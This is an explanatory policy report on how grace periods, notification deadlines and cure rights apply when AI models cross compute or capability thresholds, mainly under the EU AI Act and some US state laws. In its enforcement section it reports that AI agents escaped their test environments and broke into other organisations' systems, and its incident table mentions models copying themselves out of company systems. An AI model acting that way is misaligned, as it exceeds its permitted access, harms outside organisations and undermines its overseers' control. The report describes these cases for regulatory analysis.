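# Grace periods and correction rules for breaches of AI compute and capability thresholds

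## What it means to exceed an AI threshold

An AI threshold is a line that separates some AI models, or the companies that build them, from the rest. Laws, company safety policies and treaty proposals set thresholds mainly by the amount of computing used to train a model or by what the finished model can do. Crossing a threshold either gives a developer duties that others do not have or is prohibited. The practical questions are then when the time limit for responding starts, how long it lasts, what the developer must stop doing in the meantime, and what would count as a correction.

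### Training compute as a proxy

Developers train an AI model by running a very large amount of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, instead measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

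For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as a possible risk to society at large if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, roughly 130 times that amount.

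Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. As compute, data and model size grow together, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers describe with "scaling laws". Practical abilities improve less evenly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models.

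Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Outsiders can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours on a cloud provider's bill. Because large training runs cost many millions of dollars, a high compute threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

Training compute remains an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. Models at a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, and a developer just below it can do what once took far more compute. Improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute and cost little. Some dangerous models are also small. Researchers who turned MegaSyn,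 a drug-discovery tool, towards toxicity got tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

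A training run that ends 3% above a compute threshold is probably no more dangerous than one that ends 3% below it, which is a reason for some leniency toward small breaches. But the leniency should be limited, because a numerical threshold is useful when it saves people from arguing about danger case by case, and a rule that reopens the argument at every breach loses that benefit.

### How a capability threshold differs

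A capability threshold is a capability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk without added safeguards, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The brief's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks.

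Capability thresholds track the actual danger more closely than compute thresholds do, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has crossed one. Evaluators either give the model a fixed set of test questions (a benchmark) or probe it by hand for weaknesses (red-teaming). Two competent teams can reach different answers, and a small difference may decide which side of the line a model is on. A test can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one is far more difficult. The result may also go out of date, because new prompting methods or extra tools can bring out abilities that nobody saw during testing.

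A developer can usually foresee crossing a compute threshold and date the crossing, but it tends to discover that it has crossed a capability threshold only afterwards, sometimes without knowing when.

The EU combines compute and capability thresholds. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The provider may try to rebut this presumption but bears the burden of proof.

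### Trigger thresholds and caps

A developer may lawfully cross a trigger threshold, but doing so brings duties, much as people may earn more than the tax-free allowance but must declare the income. A cap is a limit that a developer may not cross at all. It works like a speed limit, in that a driver who exceeds it has committed an offence even if she promptly admits it.

The EU's 10^25 FLOP line is a trigger threshold, and Article 51 does not forbid larger models. A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties begin when the model crosses the line, and the Commission's view is that a provider contesting the classification must still carry them out while it waits for an answer. A provider is in breach if it fails to carry out a duty,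 and the Commission can then fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Exceeding a cap, by contrast, is itself a breach. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's figure. A developer that exceeded this limit would be in breach even if it reported the run the same day and submitted excellent safety test results.

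Some thresholds combine features of a cap and a trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that would require developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training. The threshold is a cap for developers without a permit but closer to a trigger for those that have one. Proposals for an outright cap may also include exceptions, such as for a multinational safety consortium or for training runs with strong evidence of safety.

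How a developer can correct a breach depends on whether the threshold is a trigger or a cap. A developer that missed a duty under a trigger threshold can usually still file the notice or run the evaluation late, and the remaining question is how much lateness to forgive. A developer over a cap has to stop, and perhaps undo what it did, because no filing would fix the breach. It cannot take back compute it has already spent. If the rules give it time to correct, the violation continues during that time.

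### Four periods that are easy to confuse

People use "grace period" for several stretches of time that have different purposes. To distinguish them, suppose a developer, Tarnwick, works in a country that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a licence. The law applies from 1 January, and the regulator can impose fines from 1 July.

The months from January to July are the **grace period**, the time after a rule starts to apply but before its duties bind or anyone enforces them. Its dates are fixed and don't depend on any particular breach. The AI Act contains two versions. The first covers the duties for general-purpose models, which applied from 2 August 2025 but which the Commission could enforce only from 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls the 2026 date the end of the grace period, though the European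 Commission had insisted all along that the duties were already binding. The second gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In September, after the grace period has ended, Tarnwick trains a new model without a licence. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on 3 September, and the engineers notice on the 7th. The law gives a developer fourteen days from discovery to tell the regulator, so the **notification deadline** is 21 September. Tarnwick reports on the 10th, which meets the deadline but leaves it as far over the cap as before.

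The law also has a **cure period**, so a developer that corrects the breach within thirty days of discovering it avoids the fine. Tarnwick stopped the run when it found the problem. On 1 October, six days before the period ends, it destroys every version of the model saved after the crossing, which counts as correcting the breach under this law. The EU's rules for its 10^25 FLOP threshold have no equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure after a crossing, includes a notification deadline but no cure period.

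The last period is **the time the authority takes to act**. Tarnwick's regulator asks for the training logs in mid-October and closes the file in February. The developer gains no rights from those months. If Tarnwick had kept the model, it would have been liable to a fine from 8 October, even if the regulator had not yet opened the file.

In practice, the time an authority takes before acting formally can feel like a cure period. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where talks are not sufficient. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler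 and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One batch went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks. These requests are only a preliminary step before formal proceedings. A company that received one may well have had months to fix the problem quietly, but it had no right to that time and could not have known in advance how long it would last.

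### The parts of a correction rule

The length of a cure period means little without the rest of the rule it belongs to. The table lists the parts of that rule and what Tarnwick's invented law specifies for each.

| Part | What it settles | Tarnwick's law |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What counts towards the limit, and who does the counting | All compute spent on training the model, from the developer's own logs |
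| Start of the clock | Whether time runs from the crossing, from its discovery or from some other event | Discovery |
| Notice | Who must hear of the breach, and by when | The regulator, within 14 days |
| Interim restriction | What the developer must stop or hold still meanwhile | No further training and no release |
| Correction | What ends the breach | Destroying every version saved after the crossing |
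| Sanction | What follows if the breach outlasts the cure period | A fine |

This scheme is an inference from neighbouring rules. No AI law is known to contain all six parts for a compute cap.

Changing one part can change the effect of the rest. Without the interim restriction, Tarnwick could keep training for the thirty days, moving the model further past the cap every day. The restriction prevents this and puts most of the burden of the delay on Tarnwick, whose chips stand idle or go to other work. The effect also depends on when the clock starts. Tarnwick noticed the breach after four days, but a rival that checked its logs once a month could have kept training for weeks before its thirty days began. Starting the clock at discovery therefore rewards companies for not looking. A drafter could close that gap by starting the clock on the day the developer should have known, though there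 would be some argument about when that was.

The sanction can also depend on how the developer exceeded the threshold. Financial rules often distinguish an active breach, which results from the firm's own decision or mistake, from a passive one, which results from events outside its control. Tarnwick's breach was active because no one else was running its chips.

Very little has been written about cure periods for AI thresholds, and no known law or published proposal gives a developer a fixed time to correct a breach of a training-compute cap. Most of the work so far concerns earlier steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses at length where to set a threshold and how to update it, and ends with research questions that include how developers should report their compute use and how others should audit it. In February 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed how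 to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions. Anyone drafting a cure period for an AI cap today therefore has to borrow from laws that allow time to correct other kinds of failure and from the limits that banks and investment funds have to keep.

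## Measuring a crossing, starting the clock and calculating the overshoot

A correction rule for a compute threshold depends on the developer's estimates of how much compute it has used and when it crossed the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute, and none has set up an independent technical check.

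### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is about 990 TFLOP/s (990 trillion operations a second) with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach, is harder to estimate because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%. Someone who assumes 60% for a cluster that ran at 20% will get a compute estimate three times the true figure.

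The hardware method counts all the work the chips did, whatever the training technique. This is a drawback if a law exempts some kinds of work, because the total does not separate exempt operations from the rest. The method also leaves out work on machines the developer does not control, such as queries to another company's model.

The other method starts from the model and uses a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule suits a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters should be counted.

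The simple formula omits the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. More seriously, it counts only the training steps and misses the computing used to produce training material. Outsiders can also rarely use it, because developers tend to treat model design and dataset size as trade secrets.

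Across 23 models where both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would have developers report both results and would use the geometric mean, which favours neither. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method, so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is harmless for a trigger threshold, where an overestimate leads at worst to an unnecessary notification, but under a cap it could determine whether a developer has broken the law.

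### What counts towards the total

People disagree more about which work to count. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text or other material that AI models have generated. They also use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. All three can require a lot of computing before any parameter changes.

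AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each move and about 10^11 FLOP learning from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games reflected the program's current ability and would have been much less useful for training anything else. In general, they count compute that either updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

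Reusable synthetic data fails that test, so they would leave out the compute used to generate it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. For data that isn't, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

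In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would go further and count everything a developer spends on a project. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that V3 had learned from.

| Type of work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
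|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not counted if other models could reuse it | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Usually not counted | Counted, unless others released it openly |
| Abandoned experiments | Generally not counted | Not counted | Counted |

Casper and colleagues exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage that work. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption, because safety training is hard to separate from other training and can make a model more capable.

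The choice of count can decide whether there is a breach. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run and 4 × 10^24 FLOP generating private but reusable data for it. The model is 20% over 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count and 20% under by Erben and colleagues' count. The broad count looks safer for a cap, because a developer near the limit has an incentive to move work into an exempt category. It would need the itemised, auditable reports that Casper and colleagues propose, because companies share research between projects and someone has to decide how much of it belongs to each model.

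### When the clock should start

A clock could start when the developer can foresee the crossing, when the crossing happens or when the developer discovers it.

Companies can realistically foresee crossing a compute threshold. The AI Act's notification deadline can already run from the moment it "becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold. The Act's Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this is because computing is allocated in advance. According to a study by Erben and colleagues, a company planning its infrastructure three to twelve months before training has only a rough idea of the model's size. Trial runs two to six weeks before training give better estimates. Between two weeks and a few days before training, the company commits its chips to a final configuration, and Erben and colleagues argue that it then knows enough to notify. These timings are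 approximate because companies publish little about their planning and the study relied partly on informal conversations with their employees.

Starting the clock when a developer foresees a crossing encourages developers to change their plans early, when it is still easy to make the run smaller, but it also encourages low estimates. A developer that plans for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP does not foresee crossing 10^25, but it can extend the run if the results are promising. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, even after release, because further training of the same model adds to its total. The date when a crossing becomes foreseeable may become less clear if companies move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and have no single run to plan.

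Starting the clock at the crossing rewards careful metering. A developer that tracks its running total gets the whole cure period, while one that checks once a month may find that the period has already expired. This is reasonable for compute, because the developer holds the logs. But the date is only as accurate as the estimate behind it, and a developer at risk of a penalty will prefer whichever method gives the later date. The law would therefore have to specify the method before training begins.

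Starting the clock when a developer discovers a crossing rewards companies for not looking, and it makes the timing depend on evidence inside the company about who realised what and when. This rule never penalises a developer for failing to act on something it could not have known, but that is a weak reason to use it for compute, which developers budget and can track.

Capabilities can change late in development with little additional compute. When the research institute Ai2 tuned its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, the step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used for the original model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can significantly strengthen particular abilities relevant to severe risks. No one could detect such a change from the compute budget.

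Periodic tests can at best show that a crossing happened between two test dates. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that tools and persistent memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent, so a test of the model alone may date the crossing too late or miss it.

The clock for a compute threshold should therefore start when the developer foresees the crossing, or at the actual crossing if the developer's estimate was too low. A capability threshold often has no usable date before discovery, so the rule has to specify how often and how thoroughly developers must test. This combination of rules is an inference from what developers can know and when, and no existing law uses it.

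### How far past the limit a developer gets

If training continues at a steady speed after the crossing, the overshoot grows in proportion to the time allowed:

overshoot = training speed × length of the window

The window is the cure period, and training speed is the number of chips times peak speed times utilisation. The formula applies when the window opens at the crossing. If the clock starts only when the crossing is discovered, the delay before discovery has to be added to the window. If the clock starts when the crossing is foreseen, the lead time has to be subtracted, and the overshoot is zero when the window closes before the crossing.

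Suppose a law made 10^25 FLOP a cap (the EU's line at that figure is only a trigger) and a developer was training on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. That is the number of chips xAI's cluster in Memphis reached in July 2024. The training speed is:

100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the cap after about 2.9 days. It would take 5.8 days at 20% utilisation and just under two days at 60%.

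The table repeats the calculation for two smaller clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are related to the H100, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. To keep the comparison simple, every column assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| | 2,048 chips | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per day | 7.0 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 143 days | 18 days | 2.9 days |
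| Overshoot after 14 days | 9.8 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Overshoot after 30 days | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Overshoot after 60 days | 4.2 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

A 14-day window lets the smallest cluster go about 10% over the cap. In the same 14 days, the largest would reach almost six times the cap, and in 60 days more than 21 times. A fixed number of days is therefore far more generous to the developers with the most chips, whom a cap is mainly meant to restrain. To hold every developer to a 10% overshoot, the law would have to give the smallest cluster 14 days, the middle one 43 hours and the largest seven hours.

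A drafter could avoid this by expressing the allowance in FLOP instead of days, or by requiring the developer to pause training as soon as the clock starts. Once training is paused, the length of the grace period affects only how long the developer has to deal with the model it already has.

Measurement error also makes the crossing date less certain for smaller clusters. The Commission's 30% margin amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP at this threshold. The largest cluster performs that much in 21 hours, so even a rough estimate is enough to date its crossing to within about a day. The smallest cluster needs 43 days, so even the month of its crossing would be uncertain, and its whole 14-day overshoot would fit inside the margin of error. Strict deadlines therefore matter most for large clusters and are also most workable for them.

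When a grace period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Tarnwick, the invented developer with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, took four days to notice its crossing. On the largest cluster, that delay would have added 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14% of the cap. At the same rate, a rival that checked its logs every 30 days could have reached twice the cap before a grace period that starts at discovery had begun.

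Early notice has the opposite effect. Under the same 10^25 FLOP cap, a developer on the largest cluster that commits its chips a week before training starts has about ten days' warning of the crossing. If a 14-day window opens at the commitment, only four days remain once the run passes the cap, and the overshoot falls from 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

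Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models, has counted 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold. This is near the bottom of the range, but the count appears to date from about mid-2025, before most of the forecast period.

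Epoch's count is also partly guesswork. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4, and tried to estimate their compute. The count would miss any model that a company trained but never announced. The observers whom Bertuzzi cited in 2026 expected tens of models rather than hundreds, which also suggests that the high forecasts were wrong.

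Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have crossed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. xAI's Grok-3 was the first known model to do so. The 2027 date is still some months away, and the mid-2025 count of models at 10^25 FLOP doesn't test the projection for 10^26. If the projection holds, there will be about one new crossing a week between those two dates. If an authority gave each developer 30 days, it would have four or five cases open at any time, and each would need someone who can check a compute estimate.

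Epoch concludes that regulators will have to deal with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the present figure covers older models that probably do not pose systemic risks. Raising a trigger threshold is a reasonable way to save an authority's time, but raising a cap for the same reason would be harder to defend, because it would permit training runs the cap was meant to prevent.

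### Compute spent when a model runs

All these measures cover only training. Developers and their customers also use compute for inference, which means running the finished model. A model often does better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer. The hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured, but it shows how a developer could stay well under a threshold and still build a model with the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

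Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked US executive order on AI and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches duties to inference compute. Erben and colleagues accept this gap for thresholds aimed at developers, because they expect downstream users to adopt the techniques that use inference compute. They do count inference compute used in training, as in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Their reasoning is less convincing when the developer runs the model, either as a paid service or for its own research.

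Better accounting can close some of the other ways around a training threshold. For example, the Commission expects a developer that builds on an existing model's parameters to count the compute used to produce them. But the training total doesn't include compute used for inference. A developer that passed a cap could stop training the same day and run the model in-house on its 100,000 chips, using far more compute for each answer. Its overshoot in FLOP would not change, even as the model's work kept improving.

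## Deadlines and cure rights in AI laws

The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP, but its rules for these models don't entitle the developer to time to correct a breach without risking a fine. California and New York have their own laws for developers of the largest models, and neither is known to grant a right to cure. Some AI statutes, such as Texas's, do grant one, but they deal with how people use AI, and a violation is often something a company can stop doing.

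### The EU's notice and classification procedure

Article 52 requires a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the market) to give notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. A provider that has its compute estimate ready on the first day but sends it on the fourteenth has arguably delayed.

The two-week notice period can start before a model crosses the compute threshold, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate the model's compute before the main training run. If a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, starting in April, its notice is due by 15 March. If it had instead planned for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decided in May to extend the run past the threshold, the two weeks would run from the May decision. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the estimation method, including any approximations.

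Article 52 does not require a provider to pause training before the notice is due, however large its cluster. This is tolerable for a trigger threshold because the safety duties apply in the meantime.

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. It might use benchmark results, or forecasts of them before training ends, to show that its model is less capable than those models. A level of capability that counts as advanced this year may not count later. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it sees safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists.

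Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to refuse, it first sends the provider a draft decision so that the provider can respond. The provider's duties apply from when the model crosses the threshold. A refusal leaves them in place, while an acceptance ends them only from the day the provider hears of it. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider that ignored its duties while it waited would therefore be in breach for the whole wait, even if it turned out to be right about the model.

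The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, which the Act calls designation. If a provider crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission, its duties apply from the date of the crossing, and the Commission may fine it for the missing notice. If the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. A provider therefore gains no legal advantage by failing to notify, although in practice it can delay compliance until someone notices.

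Six months after the European Commission designates a model based on its capabilities or impact, the provider can ask for a reassessment. The provider must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and if the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure suits a model that the rest of the field has overtaken, but it does not excuse any obligations the provider failed to meet in the meantime.

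The threshold can also change, because Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A provider close to the threshold therefore has to track changes to it as well as its own compute.

### Grace periods for new and older models

Providers had until 16 August 2025 to notify the European Commission of any model above the threshold that they were already training when the duties took effect on 2 August and planned to release later. The Commission asked providers that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for those that had never released such a model.

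According to its guidelines, the Commission planned to use its power to impose fines, which began on 2 August 2026, against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A provider that failed to submit a required notice in September 2025 but complied fully by July 2026 could reasonably expect not to be fined. The first year worked somewhat like a cure period, though the guidelines contain no promise to forgive earlier breaches, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

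For models released before August 2025, the Commission applies the later deadline of 2 August 2027 throughout their lifecycle. That lifecycle includes everything a provider does to the model after the main training run starts, including further training after release. A company that keeps updating an old model can therefore keep the later date, while a competitor that trains a new one has to comply at once. This seems generous to established companies, especially if they move to continuous training.

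Under the guidelines, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this is impossible for past actions, or where retrieving information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must instead disclose and justify the gap. Disclosure can be an adequate remedy for a failure to document training data, but not for exceeding a compute cap.

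EU legislators have since lengthened other grace periods. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that moved the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit and medical devices. Legislators postponed these duties because technical standards were late and setting up national authorities had been delayed. The new dates are fixed, so companies cannot count on more time if the standards are late again. The amendment did not delay the Commission's power to fine model providers.

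### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, a signatory must have its safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The signatory must also give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. If it acts in good faith and sends an interim report, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

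The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Harm | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

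The European Commission gives companies that sign the Code some leniency. It focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed should explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

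The Commission also said in 2025 that, during the first year, it would treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not implemented every commitment immediately. This is the closest the EU has come to a general correction period for these providers. It covered only signatories and did not depend on when a model crossed the threshold.

### Corrective measures, fines and the missing right to cure

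The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that turns out to have slightly overshot the threshold has a good argument that it was not negligent if it estimated its compute carefully and stayed within the permitted 30% margin, but not if it never checked its running total. The Act thus protects some honest mistakes, but it does not set a fixed period for correcting them.

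The size of the fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, so a provider that corrects a breach quickly should pay less, but it has no right to avoid a fine entirely.

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the nearest thing to a cure. The Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes the request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

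A provider could avoid a fine through this dialogue, but it has no right to that outcome. The AI Office decides whether to open the dialogue, and the Commission decides whether to accept the provider's offer. The article sets no minimum time for correction. It also concerns commitments to reduce risk, so it is a poor fit for a provider whose only failure was a late notice.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets one fixed minimum in the procedure for fines, giving a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The 21 days are meant to let the provider answer the case against it. A provider might also use them to fix the problem, but the Commission can still fine it even if it corrects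 everything in that time.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage. It need only find that, on first examination, the provider appears to have broken the Act. These measures are discretionary, so a provider that crosses the threshold can carry on unless the Commission orders otherwise. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its binding commitments or if the case was closed based on misleading information.

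Article 80 of the AI Act, as enacted in 2024, does come close to a cure period. It covers companies that wrongly classified an AI system as not high-risk. The national authority sets a deadline for bringing the system into compliance, and a company that misses it becomes liable to fines. A company that misclassified its system to get around the rules is liable even if it meets the deadline. The EU's legislators therefore knew how to write such a rule, but they did not write one for the compute threshold.

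### Enforcement in the EU up to December 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of models whose providers had failed to notify.

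The most serious cases so far concern incidents rather than thresholds. During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office was then only requesting information, because the companies' voluntary answers had not been sufficient. It had found no infringement and imposed no sanction, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted.

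The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company that discovers an incident late could meet the Code's five-day deadline and still report it months after the event.

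Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The same uncertainty affects the compute threshold, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market. A developer that trains far above 10^25 FLOP and keeps the model for its own use could therefore argue that it never had to notify anyone. The Commission's advice to notify before training helps only if the developer intends to release the model.

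As of early December 2026, there are no known fines under these rules and no public cases about late notice of crossing the threshold, so it is too early to say how much time the Commission will give providers in practice. Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always a request for information and that formal investigations could follow.

### Frontier-model laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two figures.

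Crossing 10^26 FLOP does not start a notification deadline in California. A developer becomes covered when it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold, but it does not have to publish a report on the model until it releases it. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a model can cross the threshold after release.

The revenue threshold works by calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. It must then have a published safety framework, and the statute gives it no extra time to write one. A company can usually foresee this date months ahead, which makes the deadline less harsh.

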